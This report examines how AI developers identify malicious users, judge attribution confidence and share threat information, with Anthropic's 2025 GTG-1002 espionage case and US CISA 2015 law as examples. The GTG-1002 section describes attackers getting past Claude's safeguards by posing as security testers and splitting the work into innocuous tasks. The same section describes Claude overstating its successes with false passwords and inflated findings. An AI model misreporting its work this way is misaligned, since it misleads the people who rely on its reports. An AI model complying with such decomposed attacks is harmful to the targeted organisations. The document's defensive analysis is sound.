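# When AI developers should tell governments about suspected malicious actors

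## How AI developers identify suspected malicious users and decide whom to tell

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can monitor how people use the models they host. Occasionally they find an account that appears to belong to a spy agency, a criminal group, a weapons researcher or someone planning violence. The developer usually closes the account. It also has to decide whether to tell anyone else, such as the people the user was targeting, another company, the police or a government's cyber security agency.

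A developer has to decide whether to report a user without being certain that the user is malicious. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network might come from a thief or from a consultant the hospital hired to test it. Security researchers use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out or prepares harmful activity, and "attribution" for a judgement about who is behind an activity. Attributions can be wrong. Victims may not learn of an attack in time if the developer doesn't report a real attacker, while an innocent user who is reported may face a search or be put on a watchlist over a conversation they thought was private. Reporting also affects users who are never suspected, because those who know about it may tell the model less or switch to one that nobody monitors.

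In an early public case, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed on 14 February 2024 that state-linked hackers had been using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, and announced that OpenAI had closed their accounts. The leads came from Microsoft, whose analysts were already watching the groups' servers, according to its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). The hackers had mostly used the models to translate, fix code and look things up, and neither company found that they had gained any striking new ability. Both companies promised to keep exchanging such information with industry and "other stakeholders", but did not name governments as recipients. Reports of this kind soon became routine. OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive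 uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) in May, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) in October and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) the next February. Anthropic published its own reports in March, August and November 2025, followed in September 2026 by a much longer one, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), whose cases range from hacking and propaganda to missile guidance and virology.

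### From automated flag to investigation

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI identifies and responds to users who may be planning violence. Automated systems first scan conversations, using tools that include classifiers (models that sort text by whether it seems to break a rule), blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known prohibited files. Staff then review what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software can detect an alarming phrase but miss what the person meant. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.

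Only a small share of cases reaches the last step, an in-depth investigation. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on hard cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A report that a developer sends to an authority on its own initiative is called a referral. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because someone planning an attack may never state the target, the means and the timing. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI does not mention appeals against referrals or telling users about them.

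Espionage and organised crime call for a longer investigation, because the developer wants to know who the user is as well as what the user is doing. Some of Anthropic's investigations of this kind began with its own classifiers, and others with outside tips. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic that was producing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. In another case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban and was faking grassroots political posts in Kenya.

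Investigators then look for corroboration outside the chat logs. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched a text from Claude word for word. The match is strong evidence of where the text ended up, but not of who ordered it.

### Levels of attribution

Identifying who is behind an account involves several questions, and a developer may be sure of the answer to one but not know the answer to another. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), the cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin distinguishes three: which machine the attack came from, which person or group launched it, and which party is ultimately responsible. An AI developer has to answer two other questions first, because it starts with a conversation and an account.

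| Level | What the developer must establish | Typical evidence | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | That the use is harmful | Prompts, uploaded files, the model's output, commands sent to real systems | A security test or a vaccine study can look the same |
| Account | That the registered holder is the user, and which accounts belong together | Sign-up and payment details, login times, reused prompts | Stolen credentials, shared or resold access |
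| Infrastructure | Which machines and services the operation runs on | Network addresses, domains, malware | Rented servers, hacked machines, virtual private networks (VPNs) |
| Operator | Which person or team is at the keyboard | Language, aliases, working hours, slips, what users tell the model about themselves | Planted clues, borrowed identities |
| Sponsor | Who ordered or paid for the work | Tasking documents, contracts, choice of targets, human sources, government intelligence | Shared interests that look like orders |

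Lin illustrates the upper levels with a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic arrives from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. Someone has hacked her machine from Greece, where a Chinese citizen called George is at the keyboard. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. Technical traces can lead investigators to Arkansas and perhaps on to Greece, but they cannot prove that George was typing, since someone else may have had his password. Technical work also cannot show whether to hold Russia, China, Greece or the gang responsible, because that depends on a legal and political view of when a state must answer for what private people do.

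Investigators are sometimes more certain about a higher row of the table than a lower one. Lin recounts how the security company Mandiant concluded in 2013, with high confidence, that a hacking group belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant was far less sure of the real names of the individual hackers it had profiled. Anthropic describes nearly the reverse. It traced a hacking operation to Chinese speakers who probably live in the city of Changsha, worked out that two of them were undergraduates, and knew where one was interviewing for a job, but it named no organisation that had ordered the work.

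AI developers can see what users tell the model about themselves, which a victim's network logs don't show. The users of three Iranian propaganda accounts reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation, and Anthropic checked these details against public sources. Developers need to check such statements because users also lie to get past safeguards. One person claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting a torpedo defence proposal that Anthropic believes was meant for the Chinese navy.

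An account does not always show who is using a model. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties in 2026 ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software call a model. All of the activity appeared under the accounts of the keys' rightful owners, so a developer that reported the registered holder would have reported a victim of theft. Another account, which at first seemed to belong to a single virologist, belonged to a proxy reseller, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using that account.

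AI has also made technical sophistication weaker evidence that a government is behind an attack, though it was never conclusive. Lin notes that investigators attributed Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, to states partly because so few others had the skill to build it. By 2026 Anthropic had seen lone individuals run campaigns that would once have needed a skilled team, and it no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is responsible. A developer that still does risks blaming governments for the work of individuals.

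### What low, medium and high confidence mean

Analysts usually attach a confidence level to an attribution. Lin reproduces the definitions in US intelligence guidelines:

- High confidence generally means that the judgement rests on high-quality information, or that the question is one that allows a solid answer. It can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence, which AI developers tend to call medium, means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher level.
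- Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about their sources.

These levels describe the state of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. Lin quotes an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme in which analysts assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. "Probably" gives the likelihood, while "low confidence" means that this likelihood is poorly supported and that one new piece of information could change it substantially.

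US intelligence agencies began explaining their confidence language after a failure. According to researchers at the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the war and proved badly wrong, was among the estimates that used such language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress made the handling of uncertainty a test of analytic quality by law, and a 2007 directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and the basis for it. The current version, *ICD 203* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies to the intelligence agencies but not to private companies, which can use the same words however they like.

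Anthropic uses confidence levels with some care but does not define them. In one case of surveillance for Chinese government clients, it had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor rather than a state body. In another case, on the tracking of Uyghurs in Syria, it had low confidence that the actor was a contractor. It linked an influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. For the torpedo proposal, it declined to name a specific entity. The first assessment is the most useful to a recipient because it gives a separate confidence level for each claim. A single level for the whole case would have overstated confidence that the actor was a contractor or understated confidence that the accounts were linked.

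Outsiders can check little of this because the strongest evidence is in private conversation logs. In 2016, Lin raised a similar worry about security companies, arguing that their reports double as marketing, which rewards speed, and don't go through the formal challenge that government assessments usually face. Governments are not very open either. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the states it examined gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public accusations. Outside corroboration is sometimes available. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own findings on a method of attacking hotel guests' devices that Anthropic also saw a suspected Russian espionage group use.

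### Who can be told, and how much

Each possible recipient can do something different with a warning. Victims can change passwords and remove an intruder, and they rarely need to know who the intruder is to do so. Other AI developers can look for the same user on their own systems. A national cyber security agency can warn many organisations at once and compare the report with what others have sent. Police can search and arrest people, so they are the obvious recipient when someone's life is in danger, but their mistakes also do the most harm to a suspect. Intelligence services may hold intercepts or have human sources that could establish who is sponsoring the user, if anyone, but they work in secret, so a wrongly suspected user has little chance to object. Publishing the warning reaches defenders the developer doesn't know about, but it also alerts the threat actor and can't be undone.

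The developer can also choose how much to reveal. In rough order of how far they expose the user, the degrees of detail are:

- a trend, such as the observation that criminals now steal AI credentials in order to run their attacks on them;
- an indicator, meaning a technical trace of an operation, such as a domain or network address, that others can search for;
- account data, such as an email address, payment details or login records;
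- the text of conversations;
- the name of a person.

The order is only rough. An indicator can point to an innocent company whose server the attacker hijacked, and a few pages of someone's conversations can reveal more about them than their name does. The US Stored Communications Act also matters, because it governs how police obtain stored messages from communications providers, whether the provider volunteers them or a court compels it to hand them over.

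Developers can share different details of the same case with different recipients. When Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches, it published the domains and network address. It privately gave Apple and Google the identities of the apps' publishers, since those companies could remove the apps from their stores. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries from the public, saying that the users were working scientists, that exposure might endanger them, and that it was not accusing them of intending harm. It still shared its findings with government authorities in at least one of those cases. Anthropic usually says that it shared intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate". It seldom specifies which authorities, or whether they received conversations or only indicators, so the public record does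 not show how often users' words leave the company.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Malicious users are rare, so a much larger share of flagged users are innocent than a detector's accuracy would suggest. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any company. OpenAI's description of its process includes no error rates. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are malicious, a base rate of one in 100,000. An automated detector flags 90% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Human reviewers then forward 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

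| Stage | Malicious users remaining | Innocent users remaining | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the automated flag | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |

A detector that correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users still flags more than a hundred of them for every malicious user it catches. If reviewers then dismiss 99% of these false positives, slightly more than half of the people still under suspicion are innocent. The detector also misses 100 malicious users, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss another 90, for a total of 190 false negatives.

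The same sum is easier to adapt in the form of odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by the rate at which it passes malicious users, divided by the rate at which it passes innocent ones:

(1 / 99,999) × (0.90 / 0.001) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.81

Odds of 0.81 to 1 equal a probability of 45%. A third stage, such as an investigation, that keeps 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones would raise the odds to about 14.6 to 1, or 94%. It would also miss another 81 malicious users.

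Multiplying in this way assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently, so that reviewers are no more likely to suspect an innocent user whom the detector flagged than one it didn't. That is doubtful in practice, because a crime novelist's questions about poison may lead both the software and the reviewer to flag the novelist for the same reason. If reviewers confirmed 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 10,000 innocent users would remain along with the 810 malicious ones, and only 7.5% of the cases would be correct. An investigation helps most when it adds a different kind of evidence, such as a server that another company has already tied to an attack, and least when a third person rereads the same conversation.

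The same arithmetic shows why a good tip is so useful. Microsoft's leads in 2024 came from infrastructure that it had already connected to known groups, so OpenAI was not searching its whole user base. If one in ten accounts on such a list were malicious, a review with the same error rates as before would flag accounts of which 91% were malicious, even without an automated detector. Two accounts with identical conversations can therefore deserve quite different levels of suspicion, depending on how the developer learned of them.

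### A rule for when to share

How probable does an attribution have to be before the developer should act on it? Lin's answer is that the confidence required depends on the action under consideration, and simple expected-value reasoning makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the attribution is right, B the benefit of sharing it if it is right, and C the harm of sharing it if it is wrong. Count silence as zero. Sharing does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

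p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a developer wants to send a company the address of a server that seems to be receiving the company's stolen files. The company can stop the theft if the developer is right, and an engineer wastes an afternoon if it is wrong. If the benefit is ten times the harm (B = 10C), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Now suppose the developer wants to report a user to the police by name over some ambiguous remarks, with no sign of urgency. The police could do little with the report even if it were right, but a mistake might lead them to search an innocent person's home. If B = C/4, the threshold is 80%. The 45% probability after human review in the example above is well above the first threshold but well below the second.

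The relevant p is the probability that everything the report asserts is true. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that an operation is malicious, 80% sure who is running it if it is malicious, and 60% sure that this person works for a particular government if both earlier judgments are right. A report that makes all three claims has a 46% chance of being wholly correct (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60). Because the developer is 95% sure the operation is malicious, it could send the indicators at once and hold back the name and the government. Even when p is above the threshold, so that sharing the report is better than sharing nothing, sharing less or sharing with someone else may be better still.

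As an investigation goes on, p tends to rise while B may shrink. Lin observes that early attributions are generally less believable than later ones. But in one intrusion that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A warning to that victim has to go out while there is still little evidence, though a finding about which government was behind the attack can usually wait.

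The formula counts the harm to a person whom the developer wrongly reports, but not the effect of a known reporting policy on everyone else. Some users will stop asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a political subject once they believe that staff might pass it on. In the worked example, there are about 123,000 users for each malicious one who reaches the end of the review. If the policy harms the average user by more than 1/123,000 of the benefit of a correct report, it does more harm than good overall, even before counting false accusations. A known policy may also deter some malicious users. Others will move to a service with less monitoring or none (displacement), and the careful ones will probably go first.

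B also depends on what the recipient can do with the report. Where many lives are at stake, B may be so large that the threshold for reporting is close to zero. At B = 200C it is 0.5%, and the formula would justify sending the police all 100,900 flagged accounts before any human had read them. No police force could follow up that many, and the urgent reports would be lost among the rest, so B depends partly on how many other reports the recipient is getting. It also depends on what the recipient already knows. An agency that has other evidence about the user may be able to turn a developer's 45% into near certainty, or quickly clear the user, which is a good argument for sharing some weak suspicions with a body that can test them. The argument fails if the recipient cannot test them, or if it records the user's name without recording that the developer's confidence was low.

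## Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, its investigators established that someone was using the tool to break into other organisations' computers. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and contacted authorities. Anthropic told the public on 13 November, in a blog post and a 13-page report both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002 (GTG is short for "generative threat group").

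The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. The attackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

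### Banning, warning, reporting and accusing

Anthropic made four separate decisions in this case: to ban the accounts, warn the victims, tell authorities privately and name China publicly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists banning and attribution as separate steps but combines sharing with governments, security partners and the public into one, although those recipients need different levels of confidence.

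Anthropic only had to be confident that the users were really attacking someone before banning their accounts. If it was wrong, a genuine security tester would have lost an account, which Anthropic could restore. The bans cut the attackers off from Claude but left them with everything else, including the framework they had built to pass tasks to Claude and to ordinary open-source hacking tools. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part of the operation. The attackers could presumably connect it to another model.

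The bans also did not help organisations that the attackers had already breached. Claude had created backdoor accounts, and Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams. The victims had to remove the intruders themselves, so the warnings probably did more than the bans to limit the damage. Before warning victims, investigators needed to check whether the break-ins Claude reported had happened, since it exaggerated its successes, but they did not need to identify the attackers. Even an unconfirmed warning would have been useful, because an organisation can search its own logs. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 30 organisations it warned, how quickly it warned them, or what they found.

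Anthropic also did not name the authorities it contacted, or their countries. A suspected link to China would have been worth passing on to an agency that could test it, even at moderate confidence, as long as Anthropic stated the confidence level. What the authorities did with the information is not publicly known. SC Media noted after Anthropic published its report that no intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution.

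Accusing China in public required the most confidence, because a later retraction would not reach everyone who had heard the accusation. It was also not urgent, since Anthropic had finished its ten-day investigation weeks earlier. Naming the state may have helped some organisations judge whether they were likely targets. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that after the US senator Chris Murphy responded to the announcement, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

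### The evidence for "high confidence"

The blog post attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", while the longer report states the attribution as fact. The report calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but neither document explains how Anthropic linked the group to China.

Klein explained some of the reasoning to CyberScoop shortly after publication:

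- The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- Their targets closely matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.
- They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

Klein said that there was other evidence he could not disclose.

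The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence if the attackers used servers that only a known Chinese group controls. It would be much weaker if they rented from the same hosting company, and Klein did not specify which they did. The choice of targets is weaker evidence still, because other governments and many criminals would also like access to technology companies and banks. The working hours and the holiday suggest that the attackers were employed in China, but a private company stealing data to sell would keep the same hours as a ministry or its contractor. The public evidence makes a Chinese operation plausible but gives little indication of who ordered it, so the claim of high confidence in state sponsorship must depend largely on evidence that Anthropic withheld.

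Later descriptions of the campaign are more cautious. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, calls the attackers a "likely China nexus espionage actor", where "nexus" can mean any kind of link. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described the campaign as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" and did not mention China in that sentence. Anthropic did not announce a change of view, so this may just be loose wording, but it leaves readers unsure how confident the company still is.

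Some outsiders found the attribution odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could use private models and would more likely build something in-house than use a closely watched American service. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

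This objection carries little weight, since Chinese state-linked groups were already using OpenAI's models by early 2024.

### The dispute over unpublished evidence

Security companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, but Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and that existing defences could detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes a harsher post, in which Beaumont suggested that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being "called out". Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details.

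Other critics made similar complaints. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report would normally contain, including domains, file hashes, network addresses and the names of the attackers' tools, and said readers could verify very little. Kostas T, a consultant, objected that Anthropic had given defenders neither an indicator nor an "attribution hint". Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures so defenders could learn from them.

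Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, a practice that a 2015 US law was written to protect. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," Klein told CyberScoop. This partly answers the complaint that defenders had nothing to work with. A hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement still could not search for the attackers, who may well have hacked organisations without using Claude. Private sharing also does not help the public check the accusation against China.

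A developer can have good reasons to withhold evidence. Attackers read these reports and abandon servers that appear in them, which can end another investigator's surveillance. Technical details may identify a victim or reveal how the developer detects misuse, and partners may have supplied information on condition that it stays secret. Alerting the attackers was less of a danger in this case because they had known since September that Anthropic was banning their accounts. None of these reasons explains why the report omitted the grounds that Klein soon gave a journalist. Anthropic could have published those grounds, with a confidence level for each step linking the accounts to the Chinese state, without exposing any servers.

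The blog post also overstated the speed of the attack. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The longer report had the right figure, so readers could notice the discrepancy, but they had no logs to check which figure was correct.

### The Russian case of 2026

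Anthropic published more evidence and made a more modest attribution when it described a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, in September 2026. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It stole email from drone component makers and broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to redirect guests to its own servers and try to infect their devices. Anthropic named the group's malware and published indicators. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's similar reporting, which lacked indicators, but noted that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

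Anthropic described its attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's own evidence included a Russian-speaking operator who used the handle "JackPoterz", and methods and targets that fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic gave no confidence level. "Consistent with" is a weak claim because the same evidence may also fit other explanations, but readers at least learn from it that others had publicly linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard.

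Defenders could act on the hotel attacks before anyone had publicly settled which Russian service, if any, was responsible. On 23 July 2026, the security company ReliaQuest published *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues. The report listed four domains that imitated Microsoft services and advised companies to route travelling employees' traffic through a VPN. The attackers' methods resembled those of APT28, which is part of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, rather than the SVR. Capraro and colleagues declined to attribute the campaign to APT28 because they had found no shared servers or code.

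Eight days later, Microsoft (2026) attributed the campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, though it acknowledged some similarities to APT28. Microsoft's indicators included the same four domains, which companies could block from 23 July without waiting for the attribution. If Microsoft is right, treating the similar methods as proof would have led ReliaQuest to accuse the wrong agency.

### When attributions confirm each other

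Microsoft and Anthropic reached compatible conclusions about the hotel attacks, but they did not work entirely separately. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic later cited public reporting to support its attribution. Readers who treat the two reports as independent confirmation may count some of the same evidence twice.

Whether the two companies' evidence is independent can greatly affect how confident an analyst should be. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the SVR is responsible, and each company's evidence is four times as likely to appear if the SVR is responsible than if it is not. If the evidence is independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If one company has only repeated the other's conclusion, the odds rise to just 4 to 1, or 80%. In this case the evidence is probably partly independent, because Anthropic could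 read the operators' prompts while Microsoft could examine their malware and servers. Neither company has published which of its conclusions it reached alone.

Attributions also build on earlier ones. Microsoft placed the hotel hackers within Midnight Blizzard partly because they resembled another group it had already placed there. If the earlier attribution was wrong, the newer one has less support. Likewise, the evidence from the overlap Klein described between GTG-1002 and earlier Chinese groups is only as reliable as the attribution of those groups to China.

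Repetition can make a single investigation look like several. Nearly every technique in the MITRE entry on GTG-1002 cites the same source, and the details match Anthropic's report. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of breaches among roughly 30 targets. Security software can also spread an attribution. Microsoft's customers may receive an alert about activity "linked to a Russian state-sponsored threat actor", but Microsoft warns that unrelated hackers can trigger the same alert. If a customer tells a government that the alert was a Russian attack, the customer's report may look like fresh evidence of Russian activity.

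A developer can reduce this risk by telling recipients which evidence it collected itself, which came from partners, and whether its analysts formed a view before seeing anyone else's label.

### What skill no longer reveals

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts that for decades, investigators took sophistication as a sign of state backing and attributed crude operations to amateurs or petty criminals. In its 2025 report, Anthropic still used some of this language, comparing GTG-1002 in scale to "nation-state campaigns", but it also warned that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download frameworks that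 reproduced much of them.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that one in ten of the operations a developer investigates is state-sponsored, and that 60% of those look sophisticated. If 3% of the other operations also look sophisticated, a sophisticated-looking operation has a 69% chance of being state-sponsored. If AI raises that 3% to 30% and the 60% stays the same, the chance falls to 18%.

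Target lists can also be misleading. The Changsha group that included two undergraduates scanned foreign governments' networks and collected military documents that matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. AI may also make code less useful for identifying its programmer, because comments written by a model reveal less about the programmer's language and habits. Microsoft suspected that AI had helped write one of the programs in the hotel campaign because its style was consistent and its comments were thorough.

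### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

Because skill is a poorer guide to who is behind an attack, investigators have to rely more on similarities to known groups, which attackers can imitate. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony. Parts of the malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, resembled the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, while some researchers saw similarities to Chinese groups.

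The most striking clue was a hidden record of the software used to build the program. It exactly matched the record in a piece of Lazarus malware, which seemed to be almost conclusive evidence that Lazarus had written both. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then found that the record did not fit the rest of the program. Someone had copied it from the Lazarus malware to frame North Korea. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of cyberattacks that included this one.

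The forgers could imitate Lazarus malware because samples were available, and Kaspersky exposed the forgery by examining available samples of Olympic Destroyer. Publishing evidence gives impostors material to imitate, but it also lets outsiders find mistakes that the first investigators missed. For GTG-1002, only Anthropic and those with access to its private evidence can look for such mistakes. An impostor could fake the office hours and the holiday with almost no effort. Gaining control of a Chinese group's own servers would be much harder, so the attribution depends heavily on the kind of infrastructure overlap Anthropic found.

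## The US law on sharing cyber threat information

Anthropic shared the indicators from GTG-1002 privately. US companies used to hesitate to share indicators this way because a customer might sue over the disclosure, a regulator might use the information against the company that supplied it, and competitors who exchanged information might seem to be breaking antitrust law. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to remove these obstacles. The act lets companies share information about cyber attacks with each other and with the federal government, but does not require them to.

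### What companies may share

The act applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Its idea of an indicator is broader than the domains and network addresses that security analysts usually mean by the word. It includes any information that is "necessary to describe or identify" one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as scanning a network for weak points;
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability;
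- the vulnerability itself;
- a way of tricking legitimate users into letting an attacker in;
- the channel through which attackers control hacked machines;
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including what the attackers stole;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, provided no other law forbids disclosing it.

A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat, such as a software patch or a rule for spotting malicious traffic. An AI developer's filter for recognising a particular attack prompt would probably qualify. A tool that damages or breaks into someone else's system does not qualify, so the act does not protect a company that hacks its attackers.

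Everything on the list depends on there being a "cybersecurity threat". Section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code now defines this and the other key terms. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm that system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer service's terms. OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about fake political posts in Kenya probably fell outside the act, because the user was not hacking anything.

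The word "may" allows a company to share an indicator based on a suspicion, and the act does not require the company to say how confident it is.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat. It can check for such information manually or with software. The *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators*, from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, gives the example of a phishing email. The sender's address, the malicious link and the attached malware are directly related to the threat. The recipients' names and addresses usually are not, so the company should remove them.

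### Protection for companies and limits on the government

If a company follows these rules, nobody can sue it for sharing an indicator. But when it shares electronically with the federal government, it gets this protection only if it uses the channel that DHS runs, with narrow exceptions such as follow-up messages about an indicator it has already shared. A developer may still email the FBI directly and keep the act's other protections, but it loses its protection against lawsuits. The act does not authorise sharing with foreign governments, so a developer that wanted to warn a Ukrainian ministry about GTG-20006 would have to rely on other law.

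Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or helping each other investigate an attack, although fixing prices remains illegal. The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests. Companies that share information keep any trade secret protection or legal privilege they had.

Federal agencies may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. They may use it to protect computer systems and to look for the source of an attack. They may also use it to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and to serious threats to children. Prosecutors may use it in cases that arise from those threats of death, injury or economic harm, and in cases of hacking, fraud, identity theft, espionage or theft of trade secrets. These uses go well beyond defending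 networks, so a domain that a developer shares for others to block might become evidence in an espionage trial.

No federal, state or local government may use the shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, although agencies may draw on them when writing cyber security rules. This restriction helps AI developers, because reporting an attack carried out with their model also discloses that their safeguards failed. It applies only to the shared indicators, so a regulator that hears about the same failure from a victim can still act on it.

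### An AI developer's file, item by item

For most of the information it covers, the act overrides other laws, including the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing messages. A developer investigating an account whose user seems to be planning a phishing campaign against hospitals would need another legal basis to share anything in its file that the act doesn't cover.

| Item in the file | Does the act cover it? | Reason |
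|---|---|---|
| Domain that hosts a fake hospital login page | Clearly | It identifies how the attacker tricks users |
| Prompt containing attack code | Clearly for the code, arguably for the rest | The code shows how to exploit a vulnerability, but the surrounding conversation may not |
| Account holder's name | Arguably | It may identify the attacker, but defenders rarely need it |
| Conclusion that a foreign state is the sponsor | Arguably | It might count as an "other attribute" of the threat |
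| Question about making a virus more infectious | No | It involves no threat to an information system |
| Threat to shoot a former colleague | No | The same |

A developer that shares the prompt should include only the part that describes the attack. The act requires the developer to remove personal details unrelated to the attack, such as questions the user may have asked about a divorce or a medical problem in the same conversation.

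The name is the hardest item to classify. The government may use indicators to find the source of an attack, which suggests that Congress expected some of them to identify people. But a hospital can block a domain without knowing who registered it, so the name may not be "necessary" to describe the threat. An email address that the attacker used to register the phishing domain is more likely to be covered than a legal name from a credit card. If the hacker is using stolen API keys, the name belongs to a victim, and a developer that knows this has to remove it.

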